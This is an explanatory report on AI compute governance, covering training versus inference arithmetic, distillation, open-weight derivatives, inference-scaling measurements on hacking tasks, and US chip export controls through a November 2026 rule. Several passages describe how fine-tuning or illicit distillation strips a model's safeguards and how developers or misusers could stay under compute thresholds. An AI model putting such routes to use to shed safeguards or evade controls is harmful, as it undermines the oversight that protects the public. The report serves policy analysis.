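# How scarce training compute and plentiful inference change AI safety risks

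## Training, inference and the argument to be tested

AI developers need computing power, or compute, for two jobs. They use training compute to create or change a model, and inference compute to run the finished model when someone sends it a request. The same kinds of chip can do both, but a training run is one enormous calculation that thousands of chips share for weeks, while inference consists of many small calculations that can happen in different places at once. Most attempts to govern AI through compute have focused on training, because a few large laboratories carried out the biggest runs and those runs produced the most capable models. A law, a treaty or a shortage of chips might therefore restrict training but leave developers with plenty of compute for inference. Researchers disagree about what developers would do then and whether the outcome would be any safer.

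### How developers make and run a language model

A language model uses a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, to predict what comes next in a piece of text. It processes and generates text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. In pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training, developers feed the model trillions of tokens, have it predict each token from the ones before it, and adjust the weights to reduce its errors. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips.

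The resulting base model has learned a lot but follows instructions poorly, so developers train it further. Fine-tuning uses a much smaller set of chosen examples, such as questions paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times and the developer adjusts it towards the attempts that score well. Generating these attempts takes a lot of inference. Finally, developers deploy the model. Some keep the weights on their own servers and sell access through a website or an API, an interface through which other software sends requests, while others publish the weights.

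Developers count all this work in FLOP, single floating-point operations such as one addition or one multiplication. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) explains where the two rules of thumb that cover most cases come from. To process one token, a model uses each parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition, so inference takes about 2N FLOP per token for a model with N parameters. Training needs the same forward pass plus a backward pass, which works out how each weight contributed to the error and takes about 4N FLOP per token. Training on D tokens therefore takes about 6ND FLOP. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) still uses 6ND as the standard estimate for "dense" models, in which every parameter works on every token. Many newer models activate only a fraction of their parameters for each token, so N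 should count only the active parameters in those models.

Take the 32-billion-parameter model that Alibaba's developers describe in the Qwen Team's *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024), with its 18 trillion tokens of pre-training data, and suppose that a user asks it for one long answer of 10,000 tokens:

- Pre-training: 6 × 32 billion × 18 trillion ≈ 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP
- One answer: 2 × 32 billion × 10,000 = 6.4 × 10^14 FLOP

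The training run used as much compute as 5.4 billion such answers. A service producing a billion answers a day would use that much in under a week, and Ellis-Mohr and colleagues note that inference often substantially outweighs training for leading models. A small group that wants a few thousand answers needs almost no compute by comparison.

The 2N rule leaves out the compute for attention, the mechanism through which a model uses earlier text. That compute grows with the length of the text. The Qwen model has 64 layers. Assuming an attention width of about 5,000, which is typical for a model of its size, attention adds about a tenth to the compute needed for the ten-thousandth token and would double the compute needed for the hundred-thousandth.

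By the same arithmetic, fine-tuning takes very little compute. The Qwen Team fine-tuned on a little over a million examples, each at most 32,768 tokens long, and went through them twice. Even if every example had been that long, the 32-billion-parameter model would have needed only about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, less than half a percent of its pre-training compute. Anyone who downloads the weights needs compute only for the fine-tuning, because the pre-training is already done.

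### Distillation, open weights and safeguards

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, usually stronger model, the teacher. The term originally had a stricter meaning, which was training the student to match the probability the teacher gives to every possible next token. API customers normally cannot see all of these probabilities, but distillation in the looser sense that is now common requires only the teacher's text.

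An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. Modifying it, for instance by fine-tuning, produces a derivative model. The original developer cannot recall published weights.

A safeguard is anything that stops a model from giving dangerous help. Developers build some safeguards into the weights by training the model to refuse certain requests, or by removing hazardous material from its training data so that it never learns it. Other safeguards operate outside the model. Filters check its inputs and outputs, and monitors flag suspicious customers so that the company can close their accounts. A person who downloads the weights gets the trained-in refusals, which further training can weaken, but not the filters, which stay on the developer's servers. A student model doesn't get its teacher's filters either, and it learns to refuse only if its training data contain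 refusals or its developers add them.

### The argument in four links

The worry about scarce training compute and plentiful inference is a chain of four claims:

1. Training compute is scarce, because of a law, a treaty or a shortage of chips.
2. Inference compute stays plentiful.
3. Developers therefore distil stronger models and adapt open-weight ones, where they would otherwise have trained their own from scratch.
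4. Risk then moves, to models that have lost their safeguards, to derivatives that nobody has tested, and to the space left open by policies aimed at the wrong stage.

Any of these can fail. Scarcity is the easiest to document. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), the American developer Anthropic spent over ten times more on compute in 2025 than two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu AI, combined. Differences in funding explain some of that gap just as well as chip controls do, and some restricted buyers get around the controls. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that export rules depend on checking who ends up using a chip and on stopping restricted buyers from renting equivalent computing power through the cloud, but provide no way to do either.

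Whether inference stays plentiful depends on what limits training. A treaty that capped the size of training runs would not restrict inference, but a chip shortage restricts both. Epoch AI lists serving many users among the things that developers short of compute find hard. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) argues that distilling at scale also requires advanced chips, and that chip controls therefore limit distillation too. Anthropic has an interest in this argument, because it supports export controls and the distillers were copying its models. The student's developer does need chips for its own training, but the teacher's answers are generated on the chips that run the teacher. Nathan Lambert observes in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that paying for API access is one of the few ways left to get more compute for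 organisations with more money than available hardware.

The argument depends mostly on the inference that a developer short of training compute will turn to distillation. Such a developer could also invent more efficient methods, copy published ones, or rent chips abroad. Distillation has to beat those options, and estimates of its value are rough. Epoch AI guesses, on evidence it calls patchy, that distillation reduces the compute needed several-fold, but probably not tenfold. It adds that a technique that helps developers with more and less compute equally does not change the gap between them. Lambert, in *How distillation is used today*, thinks that distillation matters less than it did, because more of a model's final performance now comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model has to learn largely from its own attempts. If that is right, a limit on training compute will continue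 to constrain developers however freely they distil.

The claim that risk moves combines three claims, about safeguards, testing and policy, that need separate evidence. Anthropic considers illicitly distilled models unlikely to keep their teachers' safeguards, a prediction that experiments can check. On testing, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that developers have little ability to trace modified versions of an open-weight model once these spread, which makes it hard to examine them all. On policy, Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, finds that compute thresholds in European and American rules apply to training but not to inference. Ansari repeats a list, from earlier work by Pistillo and Villalobos, of four ways to build a highly capable model while staying under such a threshold. Three start from existing models: fine-tuning a smaller pre-trained model,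 reusing components of existing models, and expanding a model. The fourth is to use an unusually large amount of compute for inference.

Plentiful inference might also make open weights less dangerous. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, reasons that if good performance requires a lot of compute for every answer, free weights are worth less, because whoever downloads them still has to pay to run the model. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) draws nearly the opposite conclusion, that extra inference narrows the gap between open and proprietary models, so malicious users may turn to the open ones. The two arguments are more compatible than they seem, because running costs deter someone who wants to serve millions of customers but hardly deter someone who needs only a few very good answers. Ord makes an exception for the latter case, such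 as a search for information on chemical or biological weapons.

### The rival reading

On the other reading, developers would distil and adapt models even if nobody limited their training compute, because doing so takes little compute and works well. There is a lot of evidence for this. Anthropic itself describes distillation as a widely used and legitimate method, and says leading developers routinely use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026), a survey on the model-sharing site, finds that Google used the technique to train Gemma 3 and NVIDIA used it to train Nemotron 3 Ultra, and neither company is under a chip embargo. The survey also cites Alibaba's Qwen3 report, which found that distilling into small models took about a tenth of the chip hours that reinforcement learning did and gave better results. Developers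 that are not under an embargo also copy competitors. Semafor's *Elon Musk admits xAI distilled OpenAI models* (2026) reports that Musk testified in court that xAI, an American company, had done this to some extent. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) argues that Chinese developers are doing nothing qualitatively different from Western ones, and that losing access to American models would not greatly hamper them.

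In a variant of this reading, there is a shortage, but it is of data. The Interconnected blog post *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* notes that the three companies Anthropic accused in February 2026 (DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax) are all independent, whereas developers inside Alibaba, ByteDance or Tencent can draw on usage data from the parent company's other businesses. On this account, the independents distil because good training data are hard to buy in China.

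Both readings can be partly true, and Interconnects accepts both: restricted access to chips probably pushes Chinese developers to get better at distilling, and distillation is "a shortcut to more compute for anyone". How much each contributes still matters for policy. If scarcity drives the shift, each tightening of training limits has the hidden side effect of producing more stripped-down derivatives, but if low cost drives it, those derivatives will appear even if the limits are lifted.

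### Evidence that could separate them

Both readings predict that constrained developers will distil, so the fact that they do does not show which reading is correct. Better evidence would show that when a constraint changes, the developers it affects change their behaviour more than other developers do.

In *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) studied four American policy events between August 2022 and December 2024, three of them export-control measures. They counted how often developers on the code-sharing site GitHub "forked" (copied into their own accounts) repositories related to language models, and used unrelated repositories as a comparison. Around these events, forks that they associate with China rose by 0.143 per repository per week, or about one extra weekly fork for every seven repositories, while American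 forks rose by 0.012. They also found that Chinese research shifted towards saving compute, relative to American research, after the controls of October 2022.

This is the right kind of evidence for the claim that scarcity causes the shift, but the measurement is imprecise. The study infers a developer's country from the time of day, assigning every fork stamped up to hour 17 to China and later ones to the United States. Eighteen of the day's twenty-four hours therefore count as Chinese, so the Chinese group presumably includes many European and Indian developers. A fork is also very different from a distilled model. Jin and colleagues describe their result as an association, and it would be unwise to treat it as more than that.

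Comparisons between developers could also help, provided that researchers record whose model served as the teacher. Google can distil from its own large model because it had the compute to train one, while a developer without that compute has to use someone else's. Scarce training compute might therefore have little effect on how much developers distil but a large effect on whose models they distil from. This matters for safeguards because a company that distils its own model can rebuild them around the result.

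Comparing independent and big-company developers in China cannot separate the effect of scarce chips from that of scarce data. Both groups face the same American chip rules, so if only the independents distil from American models, the rules alone cannot be the reason. But the big companies probably have more chips as well as more data, and Interconnected concedes that they may distil too without having been caught. A stronger test would follow a single developer through a large increase in its compute and see whether the share of other models' outputs in its training data fell. Few outsiders could run this test today, because developers' transparency about training data is limited and inconsistent, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

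## How much extra inference can do for a finished model

A developer that cannot train a better model can still give an existing one more time on each question. OpenAI drew attention to this option in September 2024 with o1, a model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) included two charts of o1's accuracy on AIME, an exam for top American high school mathematics students. One showed accuracy rising with the compute used for reinforcement learning, and the other showed it rising with the compute used for answering. OpenAI left the numbers off the compute axes, but the axes are logarithmic, so each step multiplies the compute by a fixed factor. Ord reads the charts as showing that 100 times more inference took accuracy from around 20% to around 80%, while 100 times more reinforcement learning took it only from about 33%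 to about 66%. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) warns against relying on that comparison, because its slopes come from a handful of points and training methods have probably improved since.

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Ord compares pre-training to an employee's schooling and inference to the time the employee gets for a particular job. He attributes OpenAI's shift towards inference to disappointing returns from larger pre-training runs, possibly because good training data were running out. No law or embargo had pushed OpenAI to make the shift, which fits the view that developers adopt such methods because they are worthwhile, whether or not anyone limits their training.

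### Ways to spend inference

The simplest way to use extra inference is to let the model write more before it answers, so that it can break a problem into steps, notice a mistake and start again. But a model has to learn to use the extra length. Ord, in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, compared Anthropic's reasoning model Sonnet 3.7 with the earlier model that Ord assumes it was built on. The reasoning model scored 34 percentage points higher on a set of hard mathematics problems. At equal answer length it would have gained only 6 points, and the other 28 came from chains of reasoning up to 30 times as long. On two other benchmarks, longer answers accounted for 63% and 92% of the gain. These results come from one pair of models from one company, and the split is a little misleading because reinforcement learning made the long chains useful. A developer has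 to do that training or copy its results from a model that has had it.

Another way to use extra inference is to run the model many times on the same question and choose among the answers. With one attempt per problem, o1 solved 74% of the AIME problems. It solved 83% when OpenAI took the most common answer among 64 attempts, and 93% when OpenAI used a trained scoring function to choose among 1,000 attempts.

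Repeated attempts can solve problems that a model usually fails, but the number needed rises as the model's success rate falls. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k. For a problem that the model solves 1% of the time, 100 attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success. If the model solves it 0.01% of the time, 100 attempts give only a 1% chance, and reaching 63% takes 10,000. Repeated attempts are also useful only with a way to recognise the right answer. OpenAI entered a version of o1 in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest that allows 50 submissions per problem. Submitting 50 of its candidate programs at random would have earned 156 points on average, while OpenAI's selection method earned 213. With 10,000 submissions per problem, the model scored 362, above the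 gold-medal threshold. It needed no selection method because the contest's own grader identified the programs that worked.

Agents combine the two approaches. An agent is a model that works in a loop with tools. It runs a command, reads the result and decides what to do next, sometimes for hours. When the record of earlier steps grows too long for the model to read, the surrounding software replaces it with a summary. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) compared one long run with ten shorter runs that had the same total budget. Splitting the budget helped newer models less than older ones on all five benchmarks where they tried it. On FrontierMath, a set of expert-level mathematics problems, splitting lowered the scores of three of the newer models.

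### Measured gains at rising budgets

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has published the most detailed recent measurements, mostly on hacking tasks. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint project with the company Irregular, models could use up to 50 million tokens per attempt. Each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. Raising the budget from 10 million to 50 million tokens let models solve another 8% or so of the tasks. Older models gained less, and many stopped improving early because they lost track of what they had done or could not recover from a failed step.

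AISI's *More compute, more capability* offers an explanation for the steady rise. Across 78 hacking tasks and 211 software tasks, the compute an agent needed grew as a power of the time a skilled person would need, with an exponent of roughly 0.7 to 1.0. A task that takes a person ten times as long therefore needs about five to ten times as many tokens, so each increase in the budget lets agents complete some longer tasks. No model completed one simulated network attack, which AISI estimates would take an expert 20 hours, with a budget below 30 million tokens.

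AISI also expresses the effect as a time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes 80% of the time. For the best models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the estimated horizon from about 2 hours to about 14. The 14-hour figure is uncertain because it comes from a statistical fit near the limit of what the tasks can measure. AISI had earlier found that without the 2.5-million-token cap, models succeeded on these tasks too often for it to calculate a horizon. The direction of the effect is still clear enough, so a test with a small budget can miss abilities that a user who lets the model run longer would find.

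Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, raises a different objection. Its *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* argues that a gain counts as inference scaling only if the model's cost rises as a fraction of what a person would cost for the same task. If a model spends ten times as many tokens on a task that takes a person ten times as long, that fraction stays the same. On this view, much of what AISI measured is that longer tasks take more compute. The distinction matters for forecasting the cost of AI labour, but less for judging whether a finished model can do a dangerous task, because either way the model can't do it without a large enough budget.

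Outside hacking the picture is uneven. McFadyen and colleagues, who work at AISI, raised budgets above the levels that published tests normally allow and averaged the gains over six models:

| Benchmark | Field | Usual budget (tokens) | Raised budget (tokens) | Gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Expert-level mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions in many fields | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
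| TerminalBench | Command-line tasks | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (hard) | Medicine | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The small gains on the two software benchmarks are weak evidence that extra inference helps little with software, because the usual budgets were already large and the researchers less than doubled them. HealthBench provides stronger evidence of a limit, since scores barely improved when the budget rose more than 600-fold. The FrontierMath average comes from only twelve problems and varied widely between models.

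### Exchange rates between inference and training

These curves show that inference helps, but a developer under a training limit also needs to know how much training the extra inference can replace. Researchers express this as an exchange rate between the two, usually in orders of magnitude (factors of ten).

Ord cites work suggesting that 10 times more inference improves performance as much as 3 to 10 times more pre-training, with gains often levelling off after a few orders of magnitude. An earlier version of the same analysis, Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), turns this into a rule of thumb:

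effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

By this rule, 100 times more inference is equivalent to about 25 times (1.4 orders of magnitude) more pre-training. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) gives similar figures for most tasks and a much longer range for mathematics and code. The newest estimate, in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026), comes from comparing published scores of models with different amounts of training.

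| Estimate | Extra inference | Training it replaces |
|---|---|---|
| Ord | 10 times | 3 to 10 times |
| Pistillo and Villalobos, most tasks | 100 to 1,000 times | About 100 times |
| Pistillo and Villalobos, mathematics and code | 100,000 to 1 million times | 1,000 to 10,000 times |
| Ruiloba Portilla, science questions | About 14 times | 10 times |

The agreement between these estimates is weaker evidence than it looks, partly because Ord's figures and those of Pistillo and Villalobos both draw on a 2023 analysis that Villalobos co-wrote for Epoch AI, before reasoning models existed. Ruiloba Portilla's estimate rests on newer data. To score 70% on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, models trained with around 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens, and models trained with around 10^25 FLOP needed 111,300. Ruiloba Portilla gives the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, but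 those token counts differ by a factor of 14, which is closer to 1.2 orders of magnitude. The models also came from different developers and differed in more than their training compute. Finally, the estimate counts tokens rather than FLOP. A model with less training is usually smaller and uses fewer FLOP for each token, so the rate in FLOP is probably somewhat more favourable to inference.

A cleaner comparison uses two open-weight models that OpenAI released on the same day, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. The larger model had nine times the training compute, and Ruiloba Portilla found that it scored higher at every inference budget. It gained about five times as much from each additional token as the smaller model on SciCode, a test of scientific programming, though the smaller model gained more on another benchmark, tau2-bench. A single exchange rate between training and inference compute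 doesn't capture this variation, which tends to favour the larger model on harder tasks.

Even at a good rate, replacing training compute with inference compute saves compute only up to a certain number of answers, because training happens once and every answer needs the extra inference. Suppose a developer trains a model with 10^24 FLOP instead of 10^25, and makes up for it by using 10^16 FLOP on each answer instead of 10^15. This saves 9 × 10^24 FLOP on training but adds 9 × 10^15 FLOP to each answer, so the extra inference cancels the saving after a billion answers, which a very large service could produce in a day.

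### Where inference cannot replace training

Ruiloba Portilla found that scores stopped rising beyond some number of tokens in every half-year of model releases examined, although that number has generally grown with newer releases. The last gains before that point can take a huge amount of inference. Ord told 80,000 Hours that a preview version of OpenAI's o3 wrote as much text as the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* to solve a puzzle that Ord's ten-year-old could do in a couple of minutes.

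Some tasks are out of reach at any inference budget. In the formula for repeated attempts, if p is zero, the chance of success is zero for any k. Epoch AI notes that reinforcement learning has enabled models to do tasks that their predecessors could not do with any amount of inference. In AISI's simulated network attack, McFadyen and colleagues found that the oldest model they tried, Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, stopped making progress well before it ran out of tokens, apparently because it lacked the ability to go further.

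Missing knowledge is one likely reason for such a limit. A model can work out consequences of what it knows, but if it never learned the side effects of a particular drug, thinking longer will rarely supply them. This may be why HealthBench scores barely moved, though McFadyen and colleagues mention other possibilities, including a grading method that could not register further improvement. They also gave the models no tools on that benchmark. An agent with a search engine can look up public information, so the limit should apply most to knowledge that is hard to find or learned only through practice.

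Extra inference also does much less when nobody can check the answers. On Humanity's Last Exam, McFadyen and colleagues let models submit answers repeatedly. Later submissions added 25.2 points to a model's score when the software told it whether each answer was right, and 9.3 points when it did not. Even the lower figure overstates the gain, because a run counted as a success if any submission in it was correct. When the researchers counted only the first or last submission, success rates fell on most benchmarks, especially on HealthBench, where models often replaced a good answer with a worse one. In hacking and programming, an agent can run the code and see whether it works, which helps explain why AISI's curves on hacking tasks keep rising.

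### Inference at deployment and during training

Ord distinguishes inference at deployment from inference during training. At deployment, whoever runs the finished model pays for the extra reasoning every time. During training, the developer pays for the reasoning once, trains a model on the results and keeps the improvement in the weights. Ord's example is AlphaGo Zero, Google DeepMind's Go-playing system, which searched through thousands of possible continuations before each move. DeepMind repeatedly trained the network to predict the results of this search. The final system had an estimated rating of 5,185 with search and 3,055 without, while the best human players were rated in the low 3,000s. So training had brought the network itself to professional level, and search at deployment still added more than 2,000 points.

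Developers also train language models on answers that the same model or another one produced through long reasoning. In 2025, Ord had seen no evidence of a language model improving over many rounds of this training, the way AlphaGo Zero did. A limit on training compute should count inference used during training, because it changes the weights, but inference at deployment can still grow without limit after training has finished.

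### Ten tasks and ten million

Ord argues that the cost of running inference at deployment makes free weights less valuable, and so less dangerous. Suppose that training compute levels off while the best results come to require 100 times more inference per task. The same chips can then serve only a hundredth as many tasks. Someone who steals a model's weights avoids the cost of training but still has to pay for inference, which at commercial scale would cost more than the training. Ord became more cautious during 2025. In the February version, he wrote that open-weight models could become "less strategically important overall". In the October version, he kept that judgement but qualified the reduction with "somewhat" and added the exception for someone with only a few tasks.

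AISI's costs show how much that exception matters. With a limit of 50 million tokens, an average attempt cost about $10. If the normal budget is 500,000 tokens and cost is proportional to tokens, a 100-fold increase raises the price of a task from 10 cents to $10. Almost anyone can afford ten tasks at $100 instead of $1, but ten million tasks would cost $100 million instead of $1 million.

The same holds for someone who runs downloaded weights on their own chips. At 2 FLOP per parameter per token, a model with 32 billion parameters uses about 3.2 × 10^18 FLOP to process 50 million tokens, ignoring attention. Ten such tasks take 3.2 × 10^19 FLOP, or about four days on a single chip that sustains 10^14 FLOP per second. Ten million tasks take 3.2 × 10^25 FLOP, about nine times the pre-training compute of the Qwen model of that size, and would occupy ten thousand such chips for a year. By Ord's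 rule of thumb, the 100-fold budget also makes up for about 25 times less pre-training, so a misuser with ten hard questions could use older and smaller open-weight models.

The exception still requires that the extra inference works. It may not work in Ord's example of chemical or biological weapons, because a model may lack practical knowledge and checking an answer can require a laboratory. The measurements support the exception much better for hacking, because an attacker can test an exploit on a copy of the target and let the agent try again.

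Ord's reassurance about large-scale use may also be temporary. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a fixed level of capability falls by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 each year, which would cancel a 100-fold cost increase in two to three years. In one of its examples, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to solve 27% of FrontierMath in April 2025, and GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million that December. Ruiloba Portilla finds that the cost falls by a median factor of 73 each year on a broad index of benchmarks, though the estimates vary enormously. But much of the decline comes from newly trained models that are smaller or reason more concisely. If a limit on training held those models back, people running existing weights would benefit only from cheaper chips and more efficient software.

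## US chip controls on China, 2022 to 2026

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Because the same chips are used for training and inference, the controls affect both. American rules came close to separating the two only once, when they let Nvidia sell China a chip that was good at inference and poor at training. The newest rule, of November 2026, restricts both, and most of the evidence on supply suggests that China is short of advanced compute for inference as well. Chinese developers are the obvious place to look for scarce training compute combined with plentiful inference, but they may not have that combination.

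### How the controls measure a chip

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes the controls. The first version, in October 2022, restricted chips that combined fast arithmetic with fast connections to other chips. Nvidia, the American company whose chips dominate AI, responded with the H800, which had the full arithmetic speed of its H100 but slower connections. Slow connections matter mostly in training, because thousands of chips have to exchange results throughout a run, though good engineering can make up for part of the loss.

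BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) closed that route. From late 2023 the main test was total processing performance (TPP), which is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers used. The H100 does about 989.5 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989.5 × 16 = 15,832. It is twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, so the TPP is the same. The rule restricted data-centre chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more. It also restricted weaker chips with high performance for their area, because buyers could otherwise have combined several of them.

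TPP counts only arithmetic. It leaves out how quickly a chip can read its own memory, and that is often what limits inference.

### The H20, a chip for inference

Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had 15% of the H100's TPP but faster memory. Nvidia's specifications for the four chips that matter here are as follows:

| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | Connection to other chips (gigabytes per second) | Sale to China |
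|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,832 | 3.35 | 900 | Restricted since 2022 |
| H800 | 15,832 | 3.35 | 400 | Allowed until late 2023 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 4.0 | 900 | Restricted in April 2025, allowed again that summer |
| H200 | 15,832 | 4.8 | 900 | Case-by-case review since January 2026 |

Memory matters because a chip has to read all of a model's active weights to generate each token. For the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, stored at one byte per parameter, that means reading 32 gigabytes per token, which the H20 can do 125 times a second and the H100 about 105 times. The H20 is therefore faster for a single conversation, although the arithmetic units of both chips are idle nearly all the time.

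A busy service can use each reading of the model's weights for many conversations at once. Arithmetic then limits the H20 to about 4,600 tokens per second, which the H100 exceeds once it handles about 45 conversations together. These figures are upper limits that ignore attention, which adds more reading when the text is long and so favours the H20. The H100 is also better suited to processing long prompts, because a chip can work on all of a prompt's tokens at once, which makes arithmetic the limit. Arithmetic also limits pre-training, and it takes nearly seven H20s to match the arithmetic of one H100.

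The H20 was better suited to inference, but it could still be used for training. In reinforcement learning, a developer can do much of the computation on H20s by using them to generate the model's attempts, then update the weights on a smaller number of better chips.

The American government restricted sales of the H20 chip to China in April 2025. Geopolitechs' *China's Mixed Reactions to the H20 Ban Lift* gives the technical limits as 1.4 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth and 300 gigabytes per second of interconnect speed, both of which the H20 far exceeds. For a few months, the controls therefore targeted memory bandwidth, which makes a chip good for inference. The government reversed the decision in July. A speaker on ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY POD* argued that the H20 was "simply too good" to sell and that the thresholds should be lower, while President Trump called it an old chip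 that China already had. By Geopolitechs' account, American officials more or less admitted that they allowed the sales because the H20 was a downgraded product and because they wanted to hold back Huawei, the leading Chinese chip designer. Neither of these reasons depends on inference being safer than training.

### The H200 and Beijing's own limits

In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, which matches the H100's arithmetic speed and has faster memory. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect in January. Licence applications for chips of this class had faced a presumption of denial. BIS now reviews them case by case if the chip has a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6.5 terabytes per second. The rule also limits a seller's shipments of a product to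 China and Macau to half of what it ships to customers in the United States, and requires the buyer to screen for unauthorised remote users.

Licensing the H200 ended whatever separation the H20 had provided between training and inference. The H200 is as good as an H100 for pre-training and better for inference, and the volume cap applies equally to both uses.

A US export licence does not guarantee a sale, however. Chip Briefing's *Daily* (2026) reported in January that Beijing was limiting H200 orders, though the extent of its instruction was unclear. It added that giving Nvidia open access to the market would be hard to reconcile with China's push for self-sufficiency in semiconductors. Some of China's chip shortage is therefore its own government's choice. This makes it harder to attribute Chinese developers' behaviour to American controls, because relaxing those controls may not bring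 in many more chips.

### The rule of November 2026

Chinese companies could also rent chips abroad that they could not import, such as H100s in a Malaysian data centre, without breaking American law. According to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS decided in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that its export regulations did not cover providing computing capacity through the cloud.

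BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule that took effect on 19 November, ends this above a certain size. In BIS's announcement (2026), the stated purpose is to stop companies from getting around the limits on shipments by using data centres in third countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), another law firm's analysis, sets out the main provisions:

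- **Threshold:** A supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives Chinese companies access to more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP.
- **Customers:** The rule covers companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or any country under an American arms embargo, a group that includes China. A Singaporean subsidiary of a Chinese company therefore counts as Chinese.
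- **Linked sites:** Data centres count together if a network lets them share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole.
- **Later changes:** An operator that bought its chips for other customers needs a licence before it starts serving Chinese ones above the threshold.
- **Existing services:** Data centres that already exceed the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions".

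BIS also reviews these applications case by case, so the threshold triggers a licence requirement rather than an outright ban. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS considers diversion likely. Companies headquartered in the US are exempt from this second requirement if they file monthly reports (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*).

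The law now covers rented computing power, which *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* had called a gap, but its enforcement still depends on what suppliers know. BIS requires data centres and exporters to investigate who directly or indirectly owns their customers, and a buyer may try to evade this check by using a shell company.

The rule does not distinguish training from inference. Its threshold is a quantity of hardware, regardless of how the customer uses it. BIS summarises the rule's aim as making it harder for these companies to train advanced models, but its fuller explanation refers to computing power sufficient for "training or running of advanced SI models". ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", which American agencies now use in place of "AI" under an executive order.)

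BIS exempts only commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers or posts for social media users. These systems do a great deal of inference, but BIS exempts them because it does not think they pose the same threat to national security. It could have exempted language-model inference too, though operators would then have needed a way to distinguish it from training.

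### What 12 million TPP can do

A threshold of 12,000,000 TPP equals about 758 H100s, at 15,832 TPP each, or roughly four of Nvidia's newer GB200 racks, which hold 72 chips each. This is tiny compared with the largest AI data centres.

Dividing the threshold by 16 bits gives 750,000 trillion operations per second, or 7.5 × 10^17 FLOP per second. Chips in a training run spend much of their time waiting for data, so assume that they achieve 40% of this peak:

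- Useful speed: 0.4 × 7.5 × 10^17 = 3 × 10^17 FLOP per second
- In 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds): 3 × 10^17 × 7.8 × 10^6 ≈ 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP

A Chinese developer could rent this much without triggering the licence requirement. At the same speed, some typical jobs would take the following times:

| Job | Training compute (FLOP) | Time just under the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model (upper estimate) | 1.3 × 10^22 | 12 hours |
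| Pre-training that model | 3.5 × 10^24 | 4½ months |
| A run of 10^25 FLOP | 10^25 | 13 months |
| A run of 10^26 FLOP | 10^26 | 10½ years |

Training with 8-bit numbers could cut these times by up to half, because it doubles the operations per second while the TPP stays the same. Even so, the threshold rules out pre-training anything near the largest models on rented chips at one site. It hardly affects developers who adapt an existing model. Even at the upper estimate, they could fine-tune the Qwen model more than 150 times in a quarter without needing a licence.

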